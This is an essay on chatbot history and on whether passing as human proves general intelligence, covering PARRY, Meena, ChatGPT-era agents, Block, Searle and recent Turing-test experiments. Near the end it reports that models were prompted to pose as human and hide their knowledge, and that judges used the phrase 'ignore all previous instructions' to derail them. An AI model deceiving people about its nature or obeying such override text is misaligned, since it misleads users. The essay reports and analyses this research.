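In one test, eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one of them was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists and asked which interview was with the patient. Both groups did about as well as chance. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 were right, and of the 67 computer scientists who replied, 32 were right.

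Jurafsky and Martin call PARRY the first known system to pass the Turing test, but Colby and Hilf wrote that it would fail if expert judges could conduct the interviews themselves. The sample was also so small that as many as two-thirds of psychiatrists might have been able to tell PARRY from a real patient. Simulating paranoia helped PARRY because it excused replies that would otherwise have looked like errors. When an interviewer asked how it liked the hospital, PARRY answered that it didn't communicate much with others, which sounds like evasion from a suspicious patient.

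### Pattern files and borrowed replies

The next step toward a chatbot that could talk about anything was to write more rules. Richard Wallace began ALICE in 1995 and eventually gave it some 40,000 patterns, written in a format called AIML. *Conversational Agents* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) gives simple examples of the format. One pattern matches "I like" followed by anything, so the program answers "I like tennis" with "I like tennis as well". Another sends "What are you called" to the rule for "What is your name", so the author has to write the answer only once.

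Volunteers could easily extend these files by adding a reply whenever they noticed a gap. But each rule worked only for the wordings its author had foreseen. For example, if a user typed "I like nothing about this flat", the program would reply that it liked nothing about the flat either.

Retrieval-based chatbots copied their replies from records of human conversations. The program represented the user's message and each stored line as vectors, or lists of numbers. In the simplest version, each number counted how often a particular word occurred. The similarity of message q and line r was the cosine of the angle between their vectors, (q · r) / (|q| |r|). For example, "I love tennis" and "I love football" share two of their three words, so their similarity is 2/3. The program returned either the most similar line or the one that followed it in the original conversation. In practice, developers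 gave rare words more weight, so that a match on "tennis" counted for more than a match on "I".

The replies were fluent and often witty because people had written them. But they came from different people, who were describing their own lives, so the chatbot could claim to have two children in one line and none in the next.

### Learning to write replies

In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google trained a network to generate its own replies. They used a sequence-to-sequence model, a design developed for translation. One part of the network converts the message into numbers, and the other uses those numbers to generate the reply one word at a time. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each of which depends on the message and the preceding words.

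"A Neural Conversational Model" (Vinyals and Le, 2015) describes two chatbots, one trained on conversations from a computer helpdesk and the other on film subtitles, with each line treated as the reply to the line before. Neither used hand-written rules for conversation. Human judges compared the subtitle model's answers to 200 test questions with those of Cleverbot, a popular chatbot of the time. They preferred the subtitle model's answer in 97 cases and Cleverbot's in 60, and were tied or disagreed on the rest.

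But the network had no stable character. When the researchers asked what its job was, it said it was a lawyer, and when they asked what it did, it said it was a doctor. It had learned from the lines of thousands of film characters, and nothing in its training rewarded it for staying in one character. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and Brockett, 2016) gave each speaker in the training data a separate vector and fed it to the part of the network that wrote the reply. Human judges found its answers more consistent.

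Another problem was that these models often said "I don't know". That reply fits almost any question, so it is usually fairly probable, while the probability of an interesting answer is divided among many possible wordings. In another 2016 paper, Li and several co-authors suggested penalising replies that are probable whatever the message is. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 after "How old are you?" and "Eighteen" a probability of 0.01. If their probabilities across all messages are 0.01 and 0.0001, the question makes "I don't know" twice as likely and "Eighteen" a hundred times as likely. A program that ranks replies by how many times more likely the question makes them would choose "Eighteen".

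### The 20-minute target

Amazon launched the Alexa Prize in 2016 to encourage university teams to build better chatbots. It offered an extra million-dollar grant for a system that could talk coherently and engagingly about popular topics for 20 minutes. Amazon customers talked to the systems by voice and rated them. The first winner, the University of Washington's Sounding Board, averaged just over ten minutes in the 2017 final, with a rating of 3.17 out of 5. Emory University's Emora won in 2020 with a higher rating, 3.81, but its conversations averaged less than eight minutes. None of the winners in the first four rounds averaged 20 minutes.

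The two figures can differ because a long conversation isn't necessarily a good one. A user may stay because the chatbot keeps asking questions, or enjoy the chat but leave after a few minutes to cook dinner. According to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), Weizenbaum's 1962 article used a similar measure for programs meant to look intelligent, which was the percentage of observers who were fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. Alexa Prize users knew they were talking to a machine, but the competition still measured their reactions.

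The teams didn't trust a neural network to hold the whole conversation. Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, had separate components for different kinds of reply. One used a language model trained on sympathetic conversations, another paraphrased Wikipedia, and others followed scripts about films or music. A ranking program selected which component replied. This gave the developers control over what the chatbot said, but they had to anticipate the topics, much as GUS's designers had chosen its slots.

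### Meena and its score

In 2020 Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues at Google reported that a single large network could do better than scripted chatbots. Their chatbot, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and learned from about 40 billion words of social media conversations. They also introduced a measure, the sensibleness and specificity average, designed so that vague replies such as "I don't know" wouldn't score well.

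Human raters judge whether each reply makes sense in context and whether it is specific to that context. If a user says "I love tennis", then "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit many other remarks. A reply about a favourite tennis player is both sensible and specific. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific. The score is the average of the percentages of sensible and specific replies, so a chatbot with eight sensible replies out of ten, five of them specific, scores (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35%, because raters found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific.

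Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% each for Cleverbot and Mitsuku, a pattern-based chatbot like ALICE. The researchers measured how well the network predicted text by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token in pretraining. Meena's perplexity was 10.2, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Versions of the model with lower perplexity tended to score higher, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.93).

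The result suggested that developers could make a chatbot more sensible just by making it better at predicting the next token, without any theory of conversation. But the study compared versions of only one system, Meena. Better settings for choosing words and a filter for unsuitable replies also raised Meena's score from 72% to 79% without changing its perplexity, so prediction wasn't the only thing that mattered. Raters weren't asked to check whether the replies were true. The study is good evidence that better prediction improves small talk, which requires much less than general competence.

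### From BlenderBot to ChatGPT

A few months later, Stephen Roller and colleagues at Facebook released BlenderBot, whose largest version had 9.4 billion parameters. They trained it first on Reddit discussions and then on smaller sets of conversations in which people showed empathy, used knowledge or kept to a given personality. When judges compared its conversations with Meena's, 75% said they would prefer BlenderBot for a long conversation. A rule against very short replies contributed to this preference.

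BlenderBot was engaging partly because it talked like a person, even when what it said couldn't be true. In a conversation that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a user asks it to sing a song. It promises one by the end of the day, then asks for a few more days, saying it is a teacher and doesn't have much free time. The reply is a good prediction of human text, since teachers do write such things, but a poor answer from a program, which has no job.

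Google's LaMDA, which Romal Thoppilan and colleagues described in 2022, addressed some of these failings. It had 137 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it further on people's ratings of its replies, including whether they were safe and interesting. To make its factual claims more reliable, they also taught it to consult a search engine, a calculator and a translator before replying. The ELIZA effect still persisted. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly argued that LaMDA was sentient, based on his conversations with it, but Google rejected the claim.

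OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its developers had started with a model pretrained on many kinds of text and code, rather than mainly on conversations, and then applied instruction tuning and RLHF. Users could chat with it about their day, but many asked it to correct a program, rewrite a letter or explain a tax form. They were using conversation to access the model's other abilities. Meena's developers had assessed whether its replies suited the conversation, but ChatGPT's users also cared whether a corrected program ran.

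### Teaching a machine through conversation

Long before this, some researchers had proposed conversation as a way to create general intelligence. In the same 1950 paper that introduced his test, Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. A teacher would use rewards and punishments, but Turing thought these carried too little information to be the whole process. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, for example, would be punished many times before finding the full text. He therefore wanted the teacher to give the machine instructions in language as well.

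Weizenbaum hoped for something similar on a smaller scale. He imagined an improved ELIZA that would reveal what it didn't understand, so people could correct it, and would learn from everyone it talked to.

The most detailed proposal came from Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni at Facebook in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015). They wanted a machine that could communicate and learn new tasks quickly, and they planned to train it in a simulated world made of text. A scripted teacher would set tasks and reward success. In an early lesson, the learner might earn a reward for issuing a command to move or look around. A later task might be to find an apple, which takes several commands in the right order. Each lesson would build on earlier ones, until the learner could pick up a new task from a verbal explanation with little or no reward. It would then move on to conversations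 with people and information from the internet.

Language models gained the ability to learn a task from an explanation through text prediction rather than a course of lessons. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could often translate a sentence or solve a simple arithmetic problem after seeing a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of text, which happened to include translations, sums and many explanations that people had written for each other.

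Prediction worked so well partly because it gives a learner many more signals than rewards do, and Turing had doubted rewards because they give so few. Every token in a text provides a correction, whereas a whole lesson may end in a single reward. A teacher who gave one reward per second, day and night, would need about 187,000 years to give as many signals as there are tokens in the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. The roadmap's scripted teacher could have worked much faster, but people would still have had to write enough lessons to cover everything the learner needed to know, while the text used for prediction was already on the internet.

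Nobody tried the roadmap with anything like GPT-3's resources, so this history doesn't rule out teaching through dialogue. Teaching also turned out to matter after pretraining. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models on people's example answers and rankings, using tens of thousands of prompts. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That preference doesn't show that the smaller model was more capable, and this kind of training doesn't give a small model a large one's knowledge. Most likely, learning to predict text supplied most of the breadth, and comparatively brief training on human feedback made it usable.

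This supports the competence claim for learning from language more than for learning through conversation. In both Turing's proposal and the roadmap, a machine was to become capable by talking with a teacher. Developers instead trained a capable model on other people's writing and then taught it to talk.

### How the two lines merged

Before 2022, a company that wanted both a booking system and a chatbot usually had to build two programs. A model that follows instructions makes this much less necessary, because a developer can describe a new task in a paragraph instead of designing slots or collecting thousands of sample dialogues.

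The model still needed access to other programs. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services, including the restaurant-booking site OpenTable and the travel company Expedia. In June OpenAI added function calling for developers. The developer lists the available functions and the details each one needs, such as a city and a date for a flight search. The model decides when to call a function and writes the details in a fixed format, and ordinary software then runs the function.

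This is close to GUS's frame, and the system still has to ask for any missing information. But the model now chooses which form to fill in, can use several in one conversation, and can talk about something else in between. The user in Leeds can ask whether driving would be cheaper than hiring a van, a question GUS had no slot for.

### From chat to action

Most assistants in 2023 and 2024 still worked one message at a time. The model replied, sometimes after a search, and the user decided what to do next. During 2025 developers began selling agents that kept working between messages. OpenAI's Operator, released in January, could click and type in a web browser. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February, could read and edit a programmer's files, run the tests and try again if the tests failed. In July OpenAI combined web browsing, research and other tools in ChatGPT agent. Anthropic extended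 the approach to office work in January 2026 with Cowork, which can read and change documents in a folder the user chooses.

Better models made this practical, since an agent that gets one step in ten wrong will rarely finish a fifty-step job. If the steps were independent and any mistake were fatal, its chance of success would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With 99% reliability per step, it would be about 61%. Real success rates don't follow this formula exactly, because agents can recover from some errors by reading an error message or a failed test. RLVR also helped because developers could reward a model for completing a whole task instead of for writing an answer that people liked.

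Conversations often became shorter. A user might now type one request and receive one report after the agent has taken hundreds of actions. GUS's customer approved each flight before the program booked it, but someone who reads only an agent's final report may not know which choices it made for her.

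## Would passing as human in conversation prove general intelligence?

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that conversation would always distinguish a machine from a person. He accepted that somebody might build a machine that spoke, and even one that cried out when touched in a particular place. But he didn't believe it could answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest people can. He thought that people can do this because reason works in any situation, while a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it did and could never hold enough of them for every situation in life.

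Descartes was confident that no machine would give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone says to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that, by his criterion, if something we know to be a machine does this, that is evidence that machines can think.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing a woman's hairstyle when asked about his hair. The woman tries to help, but if she types that she is the woman, the man can type the same.

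Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gave the woman's part to a man. Most people now describe the game as a machine and a person each trying to convince the judge that they are the human.

Turing's question compares the machine's success with men's, so if men fool the interrogator in 40% of games, the machine should do so in 40% too. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing predicted that by about 2000, programmers would get computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions. He didn't say that this would be enough to pass, though many people have taken it to mean that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges for five minutes.

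*ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) defends the 30% figure as an acceptable threshold. A judge who questions a machine and a person together and can't tell them apart will be wrong half the time, so a machine that fools judges 30% of the time has reached 60% of the best possible result. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but judges who are right 70% of the time can evidently often tell the difference.

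### The argument from good answers

Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. He thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. He also compared the imitation game to an oral exam, which can show whether a student understands a subject or has only learned it by heart.

In Turing's example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The writer answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. This conversation would be hard to prepare for because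 each question depends on the previous answer.

The argument that passing would prove general competence goes like this:

1. The judge may ask about anything that people can put into words, and the machine doesn't know the questions in advance.
2. To pass, the machine must keep giving answers as good as a person's, whatever the judge asks.
3. Only a system with general competence could do that.
4. Therefore, a machine that passes has general competence.

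A machine that fails to pass as human may still have general competence. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play the imitation game badly.

The argument also depends on a judge who asks about a wide range of subjects, since small talk shows very little. Philosophers have mostly granted that the judge would do this, and have disputed the claim that only general competence could produce the answers.

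### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Block. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), starts from the fact that people can type only a limited amount in an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore enormous but finite. Suppose that a large team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

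1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge replies with C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his games is really theirs. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

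By "intelligence" Block means thought or reason. It is less clear whether the machine has general competence, because that depends on what competence means. If it only means giving good answers, the machine has it for an hour, since its list covers every question that could come up in that time. If it means being able to work out the answer to a new problem, the machine has none, and it is a counterexample to the claim that only a generally competent system could pass as human. People who worry that a chatbot has "just memorised" its answers usually have this second sense in mind.

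### How big the table would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine, because there are too many possible conversations. If a judge's messages contain 100 words in total and each could be any of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ strings, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block estimates that an hour of conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, counting only sentences that make sense.

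Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. One conceivable exception refutes a definition, even if no one could build it. He adds that physics might allow the machine, since matter could turn out to be infinitely divisible and a tape of any length might then fit inside a head.

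The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts the point about definitions but argues that the test can still provide extremely strong evidence. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) calculates how long any memorising machine could last in conversation. He assumes that the universe can store one bit in each of the smallest regions that physics seems to allow, which gives fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. English is quite predictable, so each word carries only about five bits. A conversation of n words therefore has about 2⁵ⁿ likely versions, and a table with one entry for each would exceed the universe's storage capacity at around 140 words, or less than a minute of normal speech. He also cites work in physics that identifies a limit on how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. This limit rules out fitting Block's tape inside a head.

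The result hardly depends on the exact size of the universe, because at that speaking rate doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds to the conversation. If Shieber's estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the machine would still run out of storage in about four minutes. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounts for the time signals need to cross a very large memory, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

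The same calculation applies to language models. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A complete lookup table of that size would cover a conversation of about eight words. Language models do memorise some passages from their training text, but they can't hold long conversations on any subject by looking up every reply.

A judge can only try a tiny sample of the possible conversations, so Shieber also calculates how much a sample can show. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling more than three-quarters of k conversations chosen at random would be less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. But real judges don't choose at random. Many open with the same few questions, which developers can prepare for. Shieber warns about demonstrations in which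 the questioner stays on topics that the machine is known to handle well. The transcript looks impressive, but a reader can't tell which topics the questioner avoided.

The claim that only general competence could sustain good answers is false as a statement of logic, because Block's machine is conceivable, but that machine doesn't refute it as a claim about machines people could build. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether another would succeed. Block suggests another possibility, a much smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as a bored or inattentive person. It's harder to see how such shortcuts could work when the questioning is longer and more varied, but experiments would have to settle how long is enough.

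There is also a dispute about how the table gets filled. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that anyone who uses the example must have a complete table in mind, not a vague collection of tricks, and may not have thinking beings fill it by acting out replies to every possible input. If they did, a great deal of thought would have gone into the answers before the test began. Block would agree, but he would say that the thought was the programmers' and not the machine's.

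### The Chinese room

Block's machine is unintelligent because of the crude way it works, and he accepts that a better program might be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle argued that no program, however sophisticated, could understand language merely by running.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of instructions in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. He follows the instructions to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know that they are answers, or even that the characters tell a story.

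One of Searle's examples is a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. If Searle were asked in English whether the man ate the hamburger, he would say no because he understands what happened, but if he were asked in Chinese, he would produce the right character by following the instructions. A computer running the program does only what Searle does in the room, so he argues that if he doesn't understand the story, neither does the computer.

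According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man alone, because the man is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, the boxes of characters and the notes he makes as he works. The whole system could understand the story even though the man doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in the speaker's brain does.

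Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

This answer assumes that if anything in the man's head understood Chinese, he would know it. Defenders of the systems reply deny this. They say his brain would be running two systems, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that you learn nothing about the second by questioning the first in English. Searle thought this absurd and objected that his critics were simply insisting that the Chinese system must understand because it gives the right answers.

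It's hard to know how much to trust intuition about Searle's example, because it makes the work sound manageable. GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for each token it produces. A person doing one operation per second nonstop would take about 11,000 years per token. Few people have reliable intuitions about what a process on that scale would understand, even though Searle could reply that speed makes no difference in principle.

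Shieber explains the disagreement over the Turing test by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. Someone can cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because a cold requires a germ. But it makes no sense to say that someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only pretending to be fluent. Searle thinks that understanding is like a cold in that it requires something beyond the right behavior, while people who accept the Turing test think that intelligence is more like fluency.

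The dispute matters much less for general competence. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone asked it in Chinese to plan a house move and the keys weren't available until noon, it would schedule the van for the afternoon. The plan would work whether or not anything in the room understood it. Even if Searle is right that conversation can't prove understanding, it might still prove competence. His question of how symbols come to be about anything is also separate from how well a system uses them.

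### A test for being human

Other critics complain that the test measures how human a machine seems. One of Turing's own examples supports them. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, his imaginary player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, though the correct sum is 105721. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would give it away, so in this respect the test rewards a machine for hiding what it can do.

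In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French illustrated the problem with an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. The islanders want to define flight, so they decide that something can fly if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats would fail. This is a good test for flying like a seagull, and French thought Turing had similarly devised a test for thinking like a human.

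He argued that a clever judge could always use what he called subcognitive questions to expose a machine that hadn't lived a human life. These questions draw on associations that people have built up without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just seen "bread". A judge could measure such effects in a group of people before the test and then check whether each player showed them. The judge could also ask players to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people find both names terrible without being able to explain why, though "Flugly" might suit a teddy bear.

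French thought that a machine would need human experiences to answer subcognitive questions as people do. That now seems less certain, because language models are trained on trillions of words, which contain a great many human associations. In any case, his argument shows that an intelligent machine could fail the test. It gives no reason to think that an unintelligent one could pass, since subcognitive questions, if anything, make the test harder. It therefore doesn't affect the claim that passing would be proof.

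In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that trying to build an artificial person distracted researchers from building useful machines, including ones that help people think in ways they couldn't manage alone. In a later article, they compared this to the history of flight, in which engineers made progress once they stopped copying birds and studied lift. A team trying to pass the test has good reason to work on its program's hesitations and spelling mistakes, which don't help it plan a move. These objections apply to the test as a research goal, but a long and demanding test might still be good evidence about a machine built for some other purpose.

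### Tests with a body

People have proposed many replacements for Turing's game. Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued for a Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to do everything that people do, including recognising objects, handling them and getting along with other people, for a lifetime if necessary. Harnad's robot would have to carry a wardrobe down a narrow staircase, while a player in the text version can only describe how to do it.

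Harnad wanted to test whether a system could connect its words to the things they describe. He also thought his test avoided Searle's Chinese room argument. He argued that Searle could do everything a symbol-manipulating program does by following a rule book, but couldn't turn light into signals that way, as a camera does. Searle had already considered giving the room a camera and motors, and replied that the man inside would only receive more symbols he didn't understand.

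The drawback of the Total Turing Test is that it demands much more than general competence. A paralysed person may be an excellent planner, and Turing kept the players out of sight so that physical abilities wouldn't count. A machine that passed Harnad's test would be very impressive, but we would learn little about a machine's mind if it failed.

### Tests of common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test with no deception and no human judge. It uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair to illustrate how understanding language depends on knowledge. Here is one of Levesque's examples:

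- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. What is too small?

The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a program can't use grammar alone to work out what "it" refers to. A person imagines putting one object into the other and sees which object's size would cause the problem. Levesque hoped that a program would need similar knowledge, and that evasive replies like ELIZA's would be useless because every question had one right answer.

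The schemas were difficult for programs at first. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% of a first round of similar questions right, little better than guessing. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced "it" with each possible answer and used a language model to calculate which complete sentence was more probable. If "because the trophy is too big" scored higher than "because the suitcase is too big", the program chose the trophy. This method got about 64% of a standard set of 273 questions right. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached about 90% by training a larger model on tens of thousands of similar problems.

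These scores were weak evidence of common sense because programs could get many of the answers in easier ways. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without using any knowledge of storms. Other researchers judged that about one question in seven could be solved by this kind of association. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested language models without training them on similar problems, and gave credit only when a model got both sentences in a pair right. Under these conditions, the models did no better than chance.

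Later models are far more capable, and the fact that models have solved the schemas doesn't mean that these later ones lack common sense. But a high score on a fixed format shows much less than Levesque had hoped. A judge in Turing's game could ask a follow-up question, such as whether the trophy would fit if someone took its base off, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow this.

### Tests of work

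Nils Nilsson, an early researcher in AI and robotics, proposed the employment test in 2005. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do, and that researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs machines could do acceptably. This test uses a scale instead of a pass or fail, and it gives developers no reason to make a machine fake typing errors to seem human.

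Unlike Turing's game, Nilsson's employment test could in principle be passed by a collection of machines built for one job each. Together they would score 100%, although none of them could do a second job. Nilsson saw this and urged researchers to build general systems that could be taught new jobs, as people can. Passing his test is evidence of general competence only if the same system does the jobs and has to learn at least some of them.

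In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a test that includes this learning, the Turing-AGI Test. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, has a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work, which might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

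Ng still lets the judge choose any task without announcing it in advance, which he thinks is the best feature of Turing's test. Developers tend to tune their systems to benchmarks with fixed questions, and he points out that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He drops the requirement to pass as human, noting that in a long-running Turing test competition, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. He mainly wants to temper claims that AGI is imminent, which he thinks often depend on lowering the standard.

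Several days of work also reveal things that an hour of conversation may miss, because the machine has to remember on Thursday what its trainer said on Monday and carry out its plans as well as describe them. But one judge can set only a few tasks in a week. A machine that became an excellent call-centre operator might be very bad at bookkeeping, so it would need to pass many of these week-long tests, with different judges and jobs, before anyone could conclude much about its generality.

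## Have machines passed as human, and what do the experiments measure?

Most Turing tests that have been run were much shorter than the one Ng proposed, often lasting just a few minutes. For many years, the best known was an annual contest that Hugh Loebner founded in 1991. As Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues recount in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), judges in the first contests had to keep to a single topic, which the contestant chose, so programmers could prepare for it. The organisers later noticed that some programs were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought, so they required the winner of the $100,000 top prize to also pass a version of Harnad's Total Turing Test. Nobody had won that prize by the last contest, in 2019.

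In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. The organisers had treated Turing's prediction about the year 2000 as a pass mark. Goostman's persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could attribute its odd English and ignorance to the boy's age and nationality, much as PARRY's judges could attribute its evasions to paranoia.

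Language models then made such tests much harder for judges. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game called Human or Not?, in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot. Players correctly identified what they were talking to 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it was a bot.

Scores from one-to-one chats like these are hard to interpret because they depend on how suspicious the judges are. In a 2024 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego, judges identified GPT-4 as human 54% of the time, but identified real people as human only 67% of the time. Turing's three-party design avoids this problem because the judge knows exactly one of the two players is human.

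### The three-party experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played up to four games as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had five minutes to question both witnesses. A typical conversation had eight messages, or about four questions and four answers.

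The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. Some of the models also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The team had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the program also gave each model a common American first name, a city and the local time, and delayed its messages by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

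Over 1,023 games, judges picked the machine as the human this often:

| System | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen say that a system passes if judges don't pick the real person significantly more often than they would by guessing. Under this rule, careless judges would let any machine pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Judges who clicked at random would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time, but these judges picked it in less than a quarter of games.

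Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 185 of 254 games, which is more than the rule requires. LLaMa's pass is less certain, because the undergraduates picked it in 49 of 108 games, and with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

Four questions are arguably too few, so the researchers ran another 396 games with 205 people from Prolific. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes, and the typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games and LLaMa in 56%. They picked ELIZA in 17%. Tripling the time didn't enable judges to identify the language models, at least with the questions they chose to ask.

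### What the judges asked

The argument that only a generally competent system could pass depends on judges asking about many subjects, which most of these judges didn't do. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, for example about the witness's job or day. They asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half the games, and in 19% they asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

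When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation had gone. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. They were also more often right when they picked a witness as the human because that witness didn't know something. To pass, a language model has to conceal much of its knowledge, as Turing's imaginary player did by making a deliberate mistake in arithmetic.

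The comparison between prompts is the most useful result for judging whether conversation is good evidence of general intelligence. The persona prompt didn't make GPT-4.5 better at reasoning, yet judges picked it as the human twice as often with the prompt as without it. GPT-4o can translate, write code and solve equations, while ELIZA can only rearrange sentences, but judges picked them about equally often. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude to be an AI. How often judges pick a system therefore can't be a good measure of its general competence.

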